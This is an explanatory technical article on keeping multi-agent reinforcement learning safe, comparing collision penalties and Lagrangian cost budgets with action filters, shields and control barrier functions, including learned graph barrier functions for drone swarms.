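# Barrier functions and factored shielding for safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning

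## Why is punishing unsafe actions not enough when many agents learn together?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a vehicle or a program, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn this way at once in a shared environment, and each affects what the others experience. Typical uses are warehouse robots, road traffic and drone swarms, where a mistake during learning can break a machine or injure someone.

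One way to keep agents safe is to use a safety filter, which checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or changes it if it would break a safety rule, such as "no two agents collide". The two main kinds are barrier functions, which come from control theory and act on continuous motion, and shields, which engineers compute in advance from a rule in formal logic. Both take considerable work to build, so it matters whether simply punishing unsafe actions would teach agents to avoid them.

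### Two robots in a corridor

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a six-cell corridor as its running example. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange one in cell 4. At each time step, each robot moves left, moves right or stays. A robot earns 10 for reaching either end of the corridor and loses 1 for colliding with the other.

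The corridor is a small Markov game, the standard model of MARL. A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states (here, the robots' positions), a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The transition probabilities and rewards depend on the joint action, the list of actions that all agents take at one time step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and each agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. At the start, an agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so it has to explore, which means trying actions to find out what they lead to.

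The two robots have nine joint actions, and three of them end in a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or each moves towards the other. Orange can therefore move left safely only if blue moves left in the same step. A list of safe actions for orange alone cannot capture this, because the safety of its move depends on what blue does. One could permit each robot only the actions that are safe whatever the other does, but then blue could only move left and orange could only move right, so they could not both stand still, even though that is safe.

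*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. If the team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0, the agent-by-agent rule blocks the best safe outcome, because neither agent can count on the other to choose 0.

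Learning makes the problem worse because the other agents' policies change during training. An action that was safe because a partner always gave way may become unsafe once the partner learns to behave differently. What an agent learned from past collisions can therefore become outdated even if its own behaviour stays the same.

### Penalties and budgets

A hard constraint is one that agents never break if the stated assumptions hold. A soft constraint only discourages violations by penalizing them or limiting their average. The simplest soft constraint is a negative reward for each collision.

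A reward-maximizing agent will risk a penalty when the expected return is high enough. Suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a collision subtracts 30, and a detour around the other robot takes ten extra steps. Without discounting, the direct route has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of a collision is below one in three. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold, but never to zero. An agent also has to collide, or at least see collisions in its training data, before the penalty can affect what it learns. Some designers instead end the episode at the first violation, as in one single-agent baseline in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). The agent then loses all its future reward, but it will still risk a violation if the expected return is high enough.

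The other common soft approach takes violations out of the reward and counts them separately. In a constrained Markov game, as Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, the agents share a team reward and also incur costs when they break a rule. The aim is to find the joint policy π that maximizes the expected reward J(π) subject to

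C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected cost, discounted and added up over time, and d is a budget that the designer chooses. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that earns 90 at a cost of 12 with one that earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first. With a budget of 8, only the second is admissible.

In practice, most algorithms for this problem turn the budget back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. They maximize J(π) − λC(π), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training the algorithm corrects the price:

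λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

with η as the step size. Overspending raises λ, and underspending lowers it. The usual multi-agent version is MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier of this kind to MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact account of it, with one multiplier per agent.

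A limit on average cost still allows individual violations. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.1, the agents may collide once in every ten episodes, or go ninety-nine episodes without a collision and then collide ten times in the hundredth. A limit on the average is what a designer wants for a quantity such as network delay, but not for collisions.

If d is zero, a policy that meets the limit never breaks the rule, because costs are never negative. But the agents can still break the rule while they learn such a policy. Adalat and colleagues run their Lagrangian baselines with a cost limit of 0, a multiplier λ that starts at 0 and a step size of 0.05. These baselines therefore start by maximizing reward alone, and λ rises only after the agents have broken the rule. If the average cost stays at 1, λ needs twenty updates to reach 1. Even a positive λ may be too small to discourage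 a costly action. In an exercise from the same textbook, an action brings 3 more reward and 0.8 more cost than average, and λ is 2. The adjusted value is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, which is positive, so the update makes the action more likely.

The multiplier is also hard to tune. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) points out that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code uses a step size of 10⁻⁷ for λ, so small that the multiplier hardly moves from its initial value and the method is close to a fixed penalty. For their comparison, the researchers raised the step size to 0.003, the smallest value at which the algorithm did not ignore the safety constraint. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable training, slow convergence and sensitivity to such settings as known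 problems of Lagrangian methods.

### What happens when the penalty goes up

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the plain penalty on four small grid maps with two agents each. They followed what they describe as the usual practice, which is to raise the penalty for a collision until collisions become negligible. The reward was −1 for each valid move, −10 for hitting a wall, and +100 for reaching the target. They used two learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. In CQ-learning, agents act independently most of the time and take each other into account only where they detect a conflict. Each of the ten runs had 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes.

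With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty never guaranteed a collision-free evaluation, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets as the penalty rose. On two of the maps, MIT and SUNY, they learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. CQ-learning did much better. Its collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty but did not reach zero. The table shows the results under the standard reward function, which penalizes a collision by 30.

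| Map | Fewest possible steps | Independent Q-learning: steps | Independent Q-learning: collisions | CQ-learning: steps | CQ-learning: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 30.35 | 20.30 | 8.66 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 46.58 | 11.60 | 10.96 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 20.84 | 0.00 | 42.93 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 10 | 34.80 | 72.60 | 13.97 | 0.30 |

The rewards reported alongside these counts suggest that each count is a total over a run's ten evaluation episodes. MIT is an exception to the general pattern, because the cruder algorithm had no collisions there and came close to the shortest route. So a penalty can work, but it seems difficult to predict where, since MIT is also one of the maps on which a higher penalty made the same algorithm's agents abandon the task. The agents also still took random actions 5% of the time during evaluation, so some of the remaining collisions may come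 from those actions and not from what the agents had learned.

Those results come from old algorithms on toy problems, but more recent evidence suggests that deep networks and longer training have not closed the gap. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) varied the safety penalty for several baseline algorithms in a simulated traffic bottleneck and found no trend between the size of the penalty and the success rate. In a test with several drones, *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian improved but levelled off below the required 100% reliability. The rival method, which used barrier functions and corrected unsafe actions, kept every pair of drones 30 metres apart. That result holds only after convergence, so it does not establish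 safety during training.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of one agent with several. Its baseline, CBF-RL, trains agents with a safety filter and penalizes them for approaching an obstacle or another agent and for needing the filter's correction. The researchers then tested the agents without the filter. In an arena with four obstacles, where agents control their acceleration and sense only their surroundings, a single agent collided in 2.7% of episodes and reached its goal 99% of the time. With three agents in the same kind of arena, 44% of episodes had a collision and only 11.4% of agents reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty for approaching, because when several agents have to cross a crowded space, every route comes near something. Much the same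 happened on the MIT and SUNY maps five years earlier. The scenes are deliberately hard, since the agents start on a circle and must all cross the middle, and the researchers who made the comparison developed a competing method.

Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions in their own training runs, with the filter on throughout. But the filter alone did not teach the agents to be safe. A standard algorithm trained with the filter, but without the extra penalties, collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had corrected the unsafe actions it proposed, so the algorithm never learned from their consequences. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by training the policy to imitate the filter's corrections, but a filter used in the ordinary way has to stay on after training.

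### The action filter

An action filter sits between the learning algorithm and the environment. At each time step, the agents propose a joint action, and the filter checks it against the safety rule in the current state. The filter passes safe joint actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, so only safe actions reach the environment. The agents can still explore, because the learning algorithm may propose any action. The filter can also be combined with penalties. In the design of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, any agent whose action the filter changes receives a fixed punishment, which helps it learn to propose better actions.

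In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) distinguish filters by what they do to an action. Masking removes unverified actions before the agent chooses, and the remaining actions are the agent's action mask. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a verified one. Projection moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one, which makes sense when actions are continuous quantities such as acceleration. Shields use masking or replacement, while barrier functions usually use projection.

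Both families are designed for minimal interference, which means that a filter should change an action only when it must, and then as little as possible. For a barrier function, "as little as possible" means keeping the executed action as close as possible to the proposed one. For several agents with discrete actions, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the phrase a second meaning, changing the actions of as few agents as possible. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left into blue, their filter lets blue stay, makes orange stay too, and punishes only orange.

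A filter has to evaluate an action before an agent takes it, so it needs three kinds of prior knowledge: a model of how actions change the state, a definition of what counts as unsafe, and assumptions about the other agents. A penalty needs only the definition, because it can be applied after a collision.

The amount of information the filter needs varies a good deal. For the corridor, the model of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues records only the distance between the two robots and how each joint action changes it. For a search-and-rescue team, they suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build the model. Xu and colleagues require more, assuming that vehicles move exactly according to a given set of equations, that all of them start in a state from which a collision can still be avoided, and that every automated vehicle cooperates and shares its position and route without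 delay. Their guarantee holds only under these assumptions, so it does not cover a car that doesn't share its route.

Wang and colleagues criticize both barrier functions and shields for this dependence. They argue that these methods need pre-training or strong prior knowledge, cannot generalize to new scenarios, and require a new filter whenever the constraints change.

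## How does a barrier function restrict what an agent may do?

A control barrier function, or barrier function for short, relies on a model made up of equations of motion. A function h defines safety by giving each state a number that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5.

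### Staying inside the safe set

The aim is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the test for this to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays in the set if and only if h is not falling at any point on the edge, where h = 0. But a controller built on that test alone does nothing until the system reaches the edge, and then intervenes abruptly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) notes that such a controller may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

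Some later methods went to the other extreme and required that h never fall anywhere in the set. The robot could then never move towards the wall, even from the far side of the room. The modern condition lies between the two. It lets h fall, but more slowly the closer the system is to the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h),

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is κ(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant that the designer picks.

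Suppose the robot controls its speed directly and γ is 1 per second. The condition then limits its speed towards the wall to h metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, it may drive at up to 2 metres per second, and with 10 centimetres to spare, at up to 10 centimetres per second. At worst, the remaining margin shrinks exponentially, as h(0)e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero. A larger γ lets the robot approach faster and slow down later.

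The condition also brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the set. Outside the set, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h must rise until the system returns.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues also report a converse for bounded safe sets. If any controller can keep the system in the set, then h satisfies the condition for some κ. In that sense the condition is as permissive as a safety condition can be. But the designer has to choose κ, and a particular choice can be too cautious.

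### Finding the nearest permitted action

In most of this literature the action u enters the equations of motion linearly. The rate of change of h then has two parts,

dh/dt = a(x) + b(x)·u,

where a(x) is the rate at which h would change if the agent did nothing, and b(x) shows how strongly each component of the action moves h. Both depend only on the current state x. The barrier condition is therefore a linear inequality in u, and for an agent that moves in a plane, the permitted actions are those on one side of a straight line.

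Let û be the action that the learner proposes. The filter solves a small optimization problem at each time step:

minimize ‖u − û‖² subject to a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −κ(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. If û breaks the constraint, and there are no other constraints, the solution is

u = û + b(x) · s / ‖b(x)‖², with s = −κ(h) − a(x) − b(x)·û.

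Here s is the amount by which the proposed action falls short. The filter moves û in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to make up the shortfall. With several constraints or limited actions there is no such formula, but standard solvers can solve programs of this size in milliseconds.

The same program can also include goals. Ames, Xu and colleagues apply it to adaptive cruise control, where the driver may set a speed higher than that of the car in front. The program can miss the desired speed (a soft constraint) but must always keep the safe distance (a hard constraint).

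### Certificates and control barrier functions

The barrier certificate, an older tool, proves that one given controller is safe. In the version that researchers introduced in the 2000s, the engineer looks for a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing while the system runs. If such a function exists, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, and proving this doesn't require calculating its paths. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) describes the control barrier function as the extension of this idea to a system whose actions have yet to be chosen. A control barrier function gives the set of permitted actions for each state.

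This difference matters for reinforcement learning because every training update changes the policy, so a certificate for the old policy does not apply to the new one. A filter that checks each proposed action against the set of permitted actions does not depend on how the policy chose it.

Multi-robot researchers mix the terms "barrier function" and "barrier certificate". Borrmann, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior*, introduced barrier functions to prevent collisions between robots, and their "certificates" are sets of constraints on the robots' actions. They designed a central version and a decentralized one, and tested the method in simulation and on real robots. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, extended it to teams in which some robots brake harder than others. The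 same three gave a fuller account in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017) and adapted the method to drones in *Safe certificate-based maneuvers for teams of quadrotors using differential flatness* (2017).

This work used simple hand-written controllers, with no learning, to drive each robot straight to its goal. But a filter that can take commands from any controller suits a learner equally well, and at least one laboratory already relied on this flexibility. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes small robots that outside users can program remotely. The operators pass every user's commands through safety barrier certificates more than thirty times a second, so that users' code cannot make the robots collide.

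Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021) brought the method into MARL in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*. They say they were the first to give each learning agent its own filter of this kind.

### A barrier made from braking distance

The wall example was easy because the robot controlled its speed directly. Real vehicles control acceleration, so their barrier function has to include speed as well as distance. With distance alone, the inequality would not contain the action, because the rate at which the distance shrinks depends on the current speed, which no action can change instantly.

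Wang, Ames and Egerstedt derive one from braking distance, and Cai and colleagues use the same formula. Take two agents a distance D apart, with a safe distance d. Let w be their closing speed, which is the part of their relative velocity along the line between them. Sideways motion only makes them circle each other, so the formula leaves it out. If the pair can reduce its closing speed at a rate A, it needs a time w/A to stop closing in and covers a distance w²/(2A) while it does so. The pair can stop in time if

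D − w²/(2A) ≥ d.

Solving for w gives a speed limit, w ≤ √(2A(D − d)), and h is the margin below that limit:

h = √(2A(D − d)) − w.

Cai and colleagues add the radial relative velocity as the last term, which is equivalent because that velocity is negative while the agents approach each other.

Next comes the rate at which h may fall. Cai and colleagues work with the reciprocal B = 1/h, which grows without limit as the pair nears the edge, and they require dB/dt ≤ Γ/B for a positive constant Γ. Inside the safe set this is equivalent to dh/dt ≥ −Γh³, the condition from before with a cubic κ. The cube makes the filter lenient when the margin is large and strict when it is small. For two agents that move straight at each other, differentiating h gives the deceleration that the filter demands from the pair:

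deceleration ≥ A·w/√(2A(D − d)) − Γh³.

Inside the safe set, w never exceeds the square root, so the right-hand side never exceeds A. Full braking therefore always satisfies the constraint, at least for a single pair. Building h from braking distance ensures this, whereas a function that merely looks plausible could require more braking than is available.

The table applies the formula to the settings of Cai and colleagues, in which the safe distance is 0.075 and each agent can accelerate or brake at up to 1, in the simulator's units. They do not report Γ, so the table uses Γ = 1. The closing speed is 0.8 throughout. If both agents brake, A = 2. If one is a fixed obstacle, only the other can brake, so A = 1.

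| Distance | Both brake: speed limit | Both brake: h | Both brake: deceleration required | Fixed obstacle: speed limit | Fixed obstacle: h | Fixed obstacle: deceleration required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.075 | 2.00 | 1.20 | none; may accelerate at 0.93 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 0.575 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.275 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 1.79 | 0.63 | −0.17 | more than the agent has |

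At a distance of 0.275, two cooperating agents are barely inside the safe set. Their speed limit is about 0.89, and the filter requires a deceleration of about 1.79 out of a possible 2. This is slightly more than necessary, since a constant deceleration of 1.6 would also stop the pair exactly at the safe distance.

Against a fixed obstacle, the same distance and speed lie outside the safe set, because the agent would need 0.32 to stop and has only 0.2 before it reaches the safe distance. The only difference is the assumption about whether the other side will also brake. If the designer wrongly assumes it will, the filter permits speeds from which the agent cannot stop in time. If the designer wrongly assumes it won't, the agent stays safe but moves more slowly than it needs to.

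The fixed-obstacle formula doesn't cover every uncooperative neighbour. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt also give a version for obstacles that move at a constant velocity, but a neighbour that accelerates towards the agent violates that assumption too. If the neighbour can accelerate as hard as the agent can brake, A falls to zero in the worst case, and so does the speed limit.

### Many neighbours, shared brakes

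An agent usually has several neighbours and some obstacles to avoid, and each needs its own barrier. The simplest way to combine the barriers is to require all of them at once, which Cai and colleagues write as a Boolean "and". In the quadratic program of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, every pair contributes one linear inequality, and an action is permitted only if it satisfies all of them. For one agent moving in a plane, each inequality rules out the accelerations on one side of a line, and the permitted accelerations form a polygon. The program picks the point in the polygon closest to the acceleration the learner proposed. The polygon can be empty when many neighbours are close, so the 2017 paper adds an emergency mode in which robots brake to a standstill.

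A central computer that checks every pair of robots must check 190 pairs for twenty robots and 4,950 for a hundred. But robots that are far enough apart cannot violate the condition whatever they do next, so each robot needs to consider only the others within a certain radius. This radius grows with the robots' top speed and shrinks as γ increases.

The robots can also work without the central computer if they divide each constraint between them beforehand. In the 2017 paper, each agent takes a share in proportion to its maximum acceleration. Two equal agents at the distance of 0.275 would each have to brake at about 0.89. The two shares add up to the original constraint, so the guarantee still holds if every agent keeps to its share.

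The division makes the filter more cautious. Suppose one agent proposes to brake at its maximum of 1 and the other proposes not to brake. A central program would require only the missing 0.79 from the second agent. With a fixed division, the second agent has to supply its full 0.89 because it cannot rely on the first to do more than its share. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt observe more generally that decentralized filters have to intervene earlier than a central one.

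In return, the decentralized program's computation time barely grows with the size of the team, because each robot chooses only its own two acceleration components. On a laptop, it took 6.00 milliseconds per step for 20 robots and 8.05 for 100, while the central program with the neighbourhood rule took 11.8 and 238.3.

To calculate its share, an agent needs its own limits, each neighbour's relative position and velocity, and the neighbour's maximum acceleration. Sensors can supply the positions and velocities, but an agent cannot immediately observe a neighbour's maximum acceleration. In their 2016 paper, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt prove that, for one way of dividing the constraint, an estimate is enough as long as it is not too high. An agent can start with the lowest value in the team and raise its estimate whenever it sees the neighbour accelerate harder than that.

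The braking formula shows why any error must be an underestimate. If an agent assumes its neighbour's maximum braking is 0.5 instead of 1, A falls to 1.5 and the speed limit in the example drops from 0.89 to 0.77, so the agent slows down earlier than it needs to. If it assumes 2, the limit rises to 1.10, and at that speed the pair cannot stop in time.

Under the same division, the agents can use different values of γ. The pair then behaves as if both used a weighted average of the two values. In simulation, the agent with the smaller γ went around the other, which drove straight to its goal. The researchers compare this to traffic making way for an ambulance. A designer could give an agent priority by assigning it a larger γ.

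In an experiment with real robots of unequal braking ability, three small Kheperas with a maximum acceleration of 2.0 m/s² had to swap places with each other and with a larger Magellan, whose maximum was 0.5 m/s². Dividing the braking in proportion to maximum acceleration assigns the small robot 80% of it in each mixed pair. The Kheperas turned aside, the Magellan kept going, and all four reached their goals. In the 2017 paper, eight Kheperas swapped places in a confined space without colliding. These are demonstrations more than tests, since neither paper reports how often the robots would succeed over many runs.

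Cai and colleagues are less explicit about the division. They leave the constraint as a limit on the difference between the two agents' accelerations, and assume that each agent knows its neighbours' positions, velocities and accelerations. But both agents choose their accelerations at the same moment. If each used the other's last measured acceleration, and that were zero, each would have to supply the whole 1.79 itself, which is more than either can. So the agents need either an agreed division or very recent measurements.

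Cai and colleagues also argue that a filter built on local information does not require complete prior knowledge of the other agents. This is only partly true, because their formula still includes the neighbour's maximum acceleration and relies on the neighbour using it to brake.

### The patrol experiment

Cai and colleagues added their filter to MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In MADDPG, each agent chooses its actions from what it can observe locally. During training, a second network evaluates those actions using all agents' observations and actions. The combined algorithm, MADDPG-CBF, trains on the corrected actions instead of the proposed ones.

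The test used a simulated square with sides of length 2, containing two agents and three fixed obstacles. One agent patrolled at random, and the other had to visit five check-in points in order, coming within 0.05 of each. An agent lost 50 for every nearby agent or obstacle within the safe distance and gained 50 for every one beyond it. The second agent gained 100 instead of 50 while it was at its check-in point. Plain MADDPG had the same rewards but no filter, so the test compares a penalty alone with a penalty and a filter together.

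Each algorithm trained in five runs of 5,000 episodes. MADDPG-CBF had no collisions in its 25,000 episodes, including the earliest ones, when its policies were untrained. Plain MADDPG had 12,634 collisions. Cai and colleagues report this as a "collision ratio" of 50.5%, which is the number of collisions divided by the number of episodes. The share of episodes with a collision may be lower, because one episode can contain several.

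The zero is good evidence that the filter worked during training in this setting. The rewards are harder to interpret, because most of the reward comes from keeping a distance, which the filter enforces whatever the agent has learned. MADDPG-CBF earned about 40,000 from the beginning, while plain MADDPG needed about 3,200 episodes to converge, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the enforced distance explains the high reward at the start. It is less clear how well the agents learned to patrol, because the paper gives no success rate and follows only one late episode in detail, in which the second agent reached all five points.

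The setting is also close to ideal for a barrier function. The simulated agents move exactly as the filter's equations assume. There is only one pair of agents, so the experiment barely tests how the filter handles many simultaneous constraints. Cai and colleagues motivate their method with uncooperative agents, but the only uncooperative elements in the experiment are stationary obstacles.

### What the guarantee assumes

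The safety proof for a barrier function holds only if the system starts inside the safe set. Cai and colleagues place their agents at random, so an agent could start too close to an obstacle, although the absence of collisions suggests that this caused no trouble. The guarantee also depends on four other conditions.

The safety guarantee requires correct equations of motion. In their experiments, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt treat each robot as a point that can accelerate in any direction, although the real robots run on wheels and have to turn first. An extra controller approximately compensates for the difference. Disturbances weaken the guarantee, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives conditions under which the system still stays within a set somewhat larger than the original. A designer can allow for this by making the safe distance larger than strictly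 necessary. Luo, Sun and Kapoor handle uncertain measurements and motion with barrier constraints that hold with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

The actuators must be strong enough to deliver the braking power that the designer enters in the braking formula. If a wet floor reduces the braking power of both agents in the example from 1 to 0.7, the true speed limit at a distance of 0.275 is about 0.75, but the filter still permits 0.89.

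The quadratic program must have a solution at every step. A solution always exists for a single pair of agents inside the safe set, because full braking satisfies the constraint, but there may be none when one agent must satisfy constraints for several neighbours at once.

Finally, the filter has to update often enough. The proof treats time as continuous, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next step. In the first row of the table, the filter permits two agents to accelerate towards each other at 0.93. If they held that acceleration for a full second, they would close a distance of 1.26, but they are only 1.075 apart. With thirty updates a second, the filter would intervene long before that. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites work on barrier functions for systems with discrete updates and delayed actions, where the condition needs an extra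 margin.

The proof also assumes that the executed action varies smoothly with the state. Reinforcement learning conflicts with this assumption because the learner adds random noise to its actions to explore. Strictly speaking, the theorem Cai and colleagues cite does not cover the agents they trained, even though those agents never collided.

This approach requires a suitable h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) names the need to find one as one of the approach's main weaknesses, along with its need for a model. Designers often do not know how large the safe set could be. If h is too restrictive, it rules out states that the agents could use safely, and if it is too permissive, it admits states from which no action can prevent a collision. School physics is enough to find h for two agents with known braking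 ability, but not for a walking robot or a dense crowd, so some researchers train a neural network to find h from data.

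## Can a barrier function be learned instead of designed?

A learned barrier function must meet the same requirement as a designed one. In every state of the safe set, the agent must be able to take at least one action that satisfies the barrier condition. The braking-distance formula ensures this for a single pair of agents, but few other systems have a known formula that does.

The simulated drones in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) show why. Each drone controls how fast it tilts, and its horizontal acceleration is g·tan θ, where θ is the tilt angle and g is gravitational acceleration. To brake, a drone must first tilt back, and it keeps moving forward while it tilts. The braking-distance formula ignores this delay, so it would classify as safe some states from which the drone cannot stop in time. For two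 drones at the same height, the inequality also doesn't contain the action, as with a barrier based on distance alone. A designer would have to work out the stopping distance for every combination of speed and tilt.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) mentions sum-of-squares optimization, which can find a barrier function automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials. But its computing time grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Training a neural network avoids this search for an exact formula but gives a weaker guarantee.

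### Turning the conditions into training losses

Qin and colleagues give each agent i its own barrier hᵢ. This is a neural network whose inputs are the agent's own state and the states of the neighbours it can observe. A second network, the controller, takes the same inputs and chooses the action. The barrier must meet three conditions:

1. hᵢ ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. hᵢ < 0 in every dangerous state, where another agent is closer than the safe distance.
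3. dhᵢ/dt ≥ −κ(hᵢ) wherever hᵢ ≥ 0, which is the barrier condition from before.

Each condition becomes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce to zero:

max(0, m − hᵢ), max(0, m + hᵢ) and max(0, m − dhᵢ/dt − κ(hᵢ)),

where m is a small margin of 0.01. If the network gives a dangerous state the value 0.3, for example, the second loss is 0.31, and training lowers the value there. Once the value falls to −0.01 or below, the loss is zero.

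The third loss depends on both networks, because the action affects how fast hᵢ changes. If hᵢ falls too quickly, training can change the barrier, the action, or both. Qin and colleagues estimate dhᵢ/dt from the values of hᵢ at two successive time steps, which accounts for the neighbours' movements without a formula for their behaviour. But training also depends on how a small change in the action would change the next state, so it needs the equations of motion.

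These losses concern only safety. A fourth loss, with a weight of 0.1, penalizes differences between the controller's actions and those of a conventional controller that steers each agent to its goal and ignores collisions. The agents collect new data during training because they reach different states as the controller changes.

If every agent starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and its third condition always holds, then no hᵢ ever becomes negative. Every dangerous state has a negative hᵢ, so no agent ever enters one, and no two agents come too close. This keeps the whole group safe without a central computer to check the joint action.

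An agent cannot satisfy its condition alone because dhᵢ/dt also depends on what its neighbours do. Qin and colleagues compare the conditions to a contract among the agents. The conditions do not protect the agents from a vehicle that runs different software.

### From 8 agents to 1,024

Qin and colleagues trained 8 agents at a time and copied their networks to control larger groups. The table gives the safety rates for drones flying through a maze and a tunnel. "Refinement" is an extra step during testing. When an action breaks the third condition, the agent keeps adjusting it until the condition holds or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. With this step, the learned barrier works as an approximate action filter.

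| Scene | Refinement | 8 agents | 32 agents | 1,024 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | yes | 99.99% | 99.87% | 99.56% |
| Maze | no | 99.99% | 98.69% | 97.41% |
| Tunnel | yes | 99.98% | 99.88% | 99.46% |
| Tunnel | no | 99.92% | 98.66% | 97.27% |

These rates measure the share of time that the average agent spends at a safe distance from others, so even 99.56% with 1,024 drones means that, on average, four or five drones are too close to another at any moment. Without refinement, the figure is about 27. The rates don't measure how many drones collided at some point in the run.

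With 32 agents, the learned barriers kept both safety and reward high, while two reinforcement learning algorithms with a penalty for danger did much worse. Those algorithms had a thousand times more training data, but they did not have the equations of motion. Simulating 32 drones with the learned controller took about 200 seconds. Qin and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which used a hand-made barrier and solved quadratic programs, would need more than 70 hours.

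### One barrier for a changing neighbourhood

The number of neighbours an agent can see changes over time, so the number of inputs to its barrier function h changes too. Qin and colleagues handle this by keeping only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours, which gives an output of fixed size. But h can then jump when a new neighbour comes into view, and a jump could take h from positive to negative even if it never falls too fast between jumps.

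Zhang and colleagues designed the graph control barrier function (GCBF) to prevent this. It treats the agents and the obstacle points they detect as nodes of a graph and connects each agent to everything within its sensing radius. The barrier has the form

h = F(Σⱼ w(i, j)·φ(i, j)),

where φ describes neighbour j as seen by agent i, w is the weight of that neighbour, and F turns the sum into a single number. The weight has to fade smoothly to zero at the sensing radius, so that a neighbour has no effect at the moment it appears or disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such h, if it satisfies its conditions everywhere, guarantees safety for any number of agents. Earlier proofs covered only a fixed number.

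In practice, a graph neural network learns the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned weights approached zero near the sensing radius, although the training did not explicitly enforce this. Their formula for the weights cannot produce an exact zero, so the trained network meets the zero-weight requirement only approximately.

GCBF+, their training method, also changes how states are labelled. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for requiring h to be positive in states where a collision has become unavoidable. In the braking example, the agent that was too close to a fixed obstacle to stop had not yet hit anything, but no valid barrier can classify its state as safe. GCBF+ therefore simulates the current controller from each state, usually for 32 steps. It labels a state safe if the simulation contains no collisions, and unsafe if there is already a collision. All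 other states stay unlabelled. The safety rate dropped when the simulation ran for only 4 steps.

The other change is to the goal-seeking actions that the controller learns to imitate. Imitating them uncorrected can steer an agent into an obstacle, so the safety and goal losses compete. GCBF+ first corrects these actions with a quadratic program that uses the latest version of h, then trains the controller to imitate the corrected actions. After training, each agent needs only its controller, and nothing checks the controller's actions.

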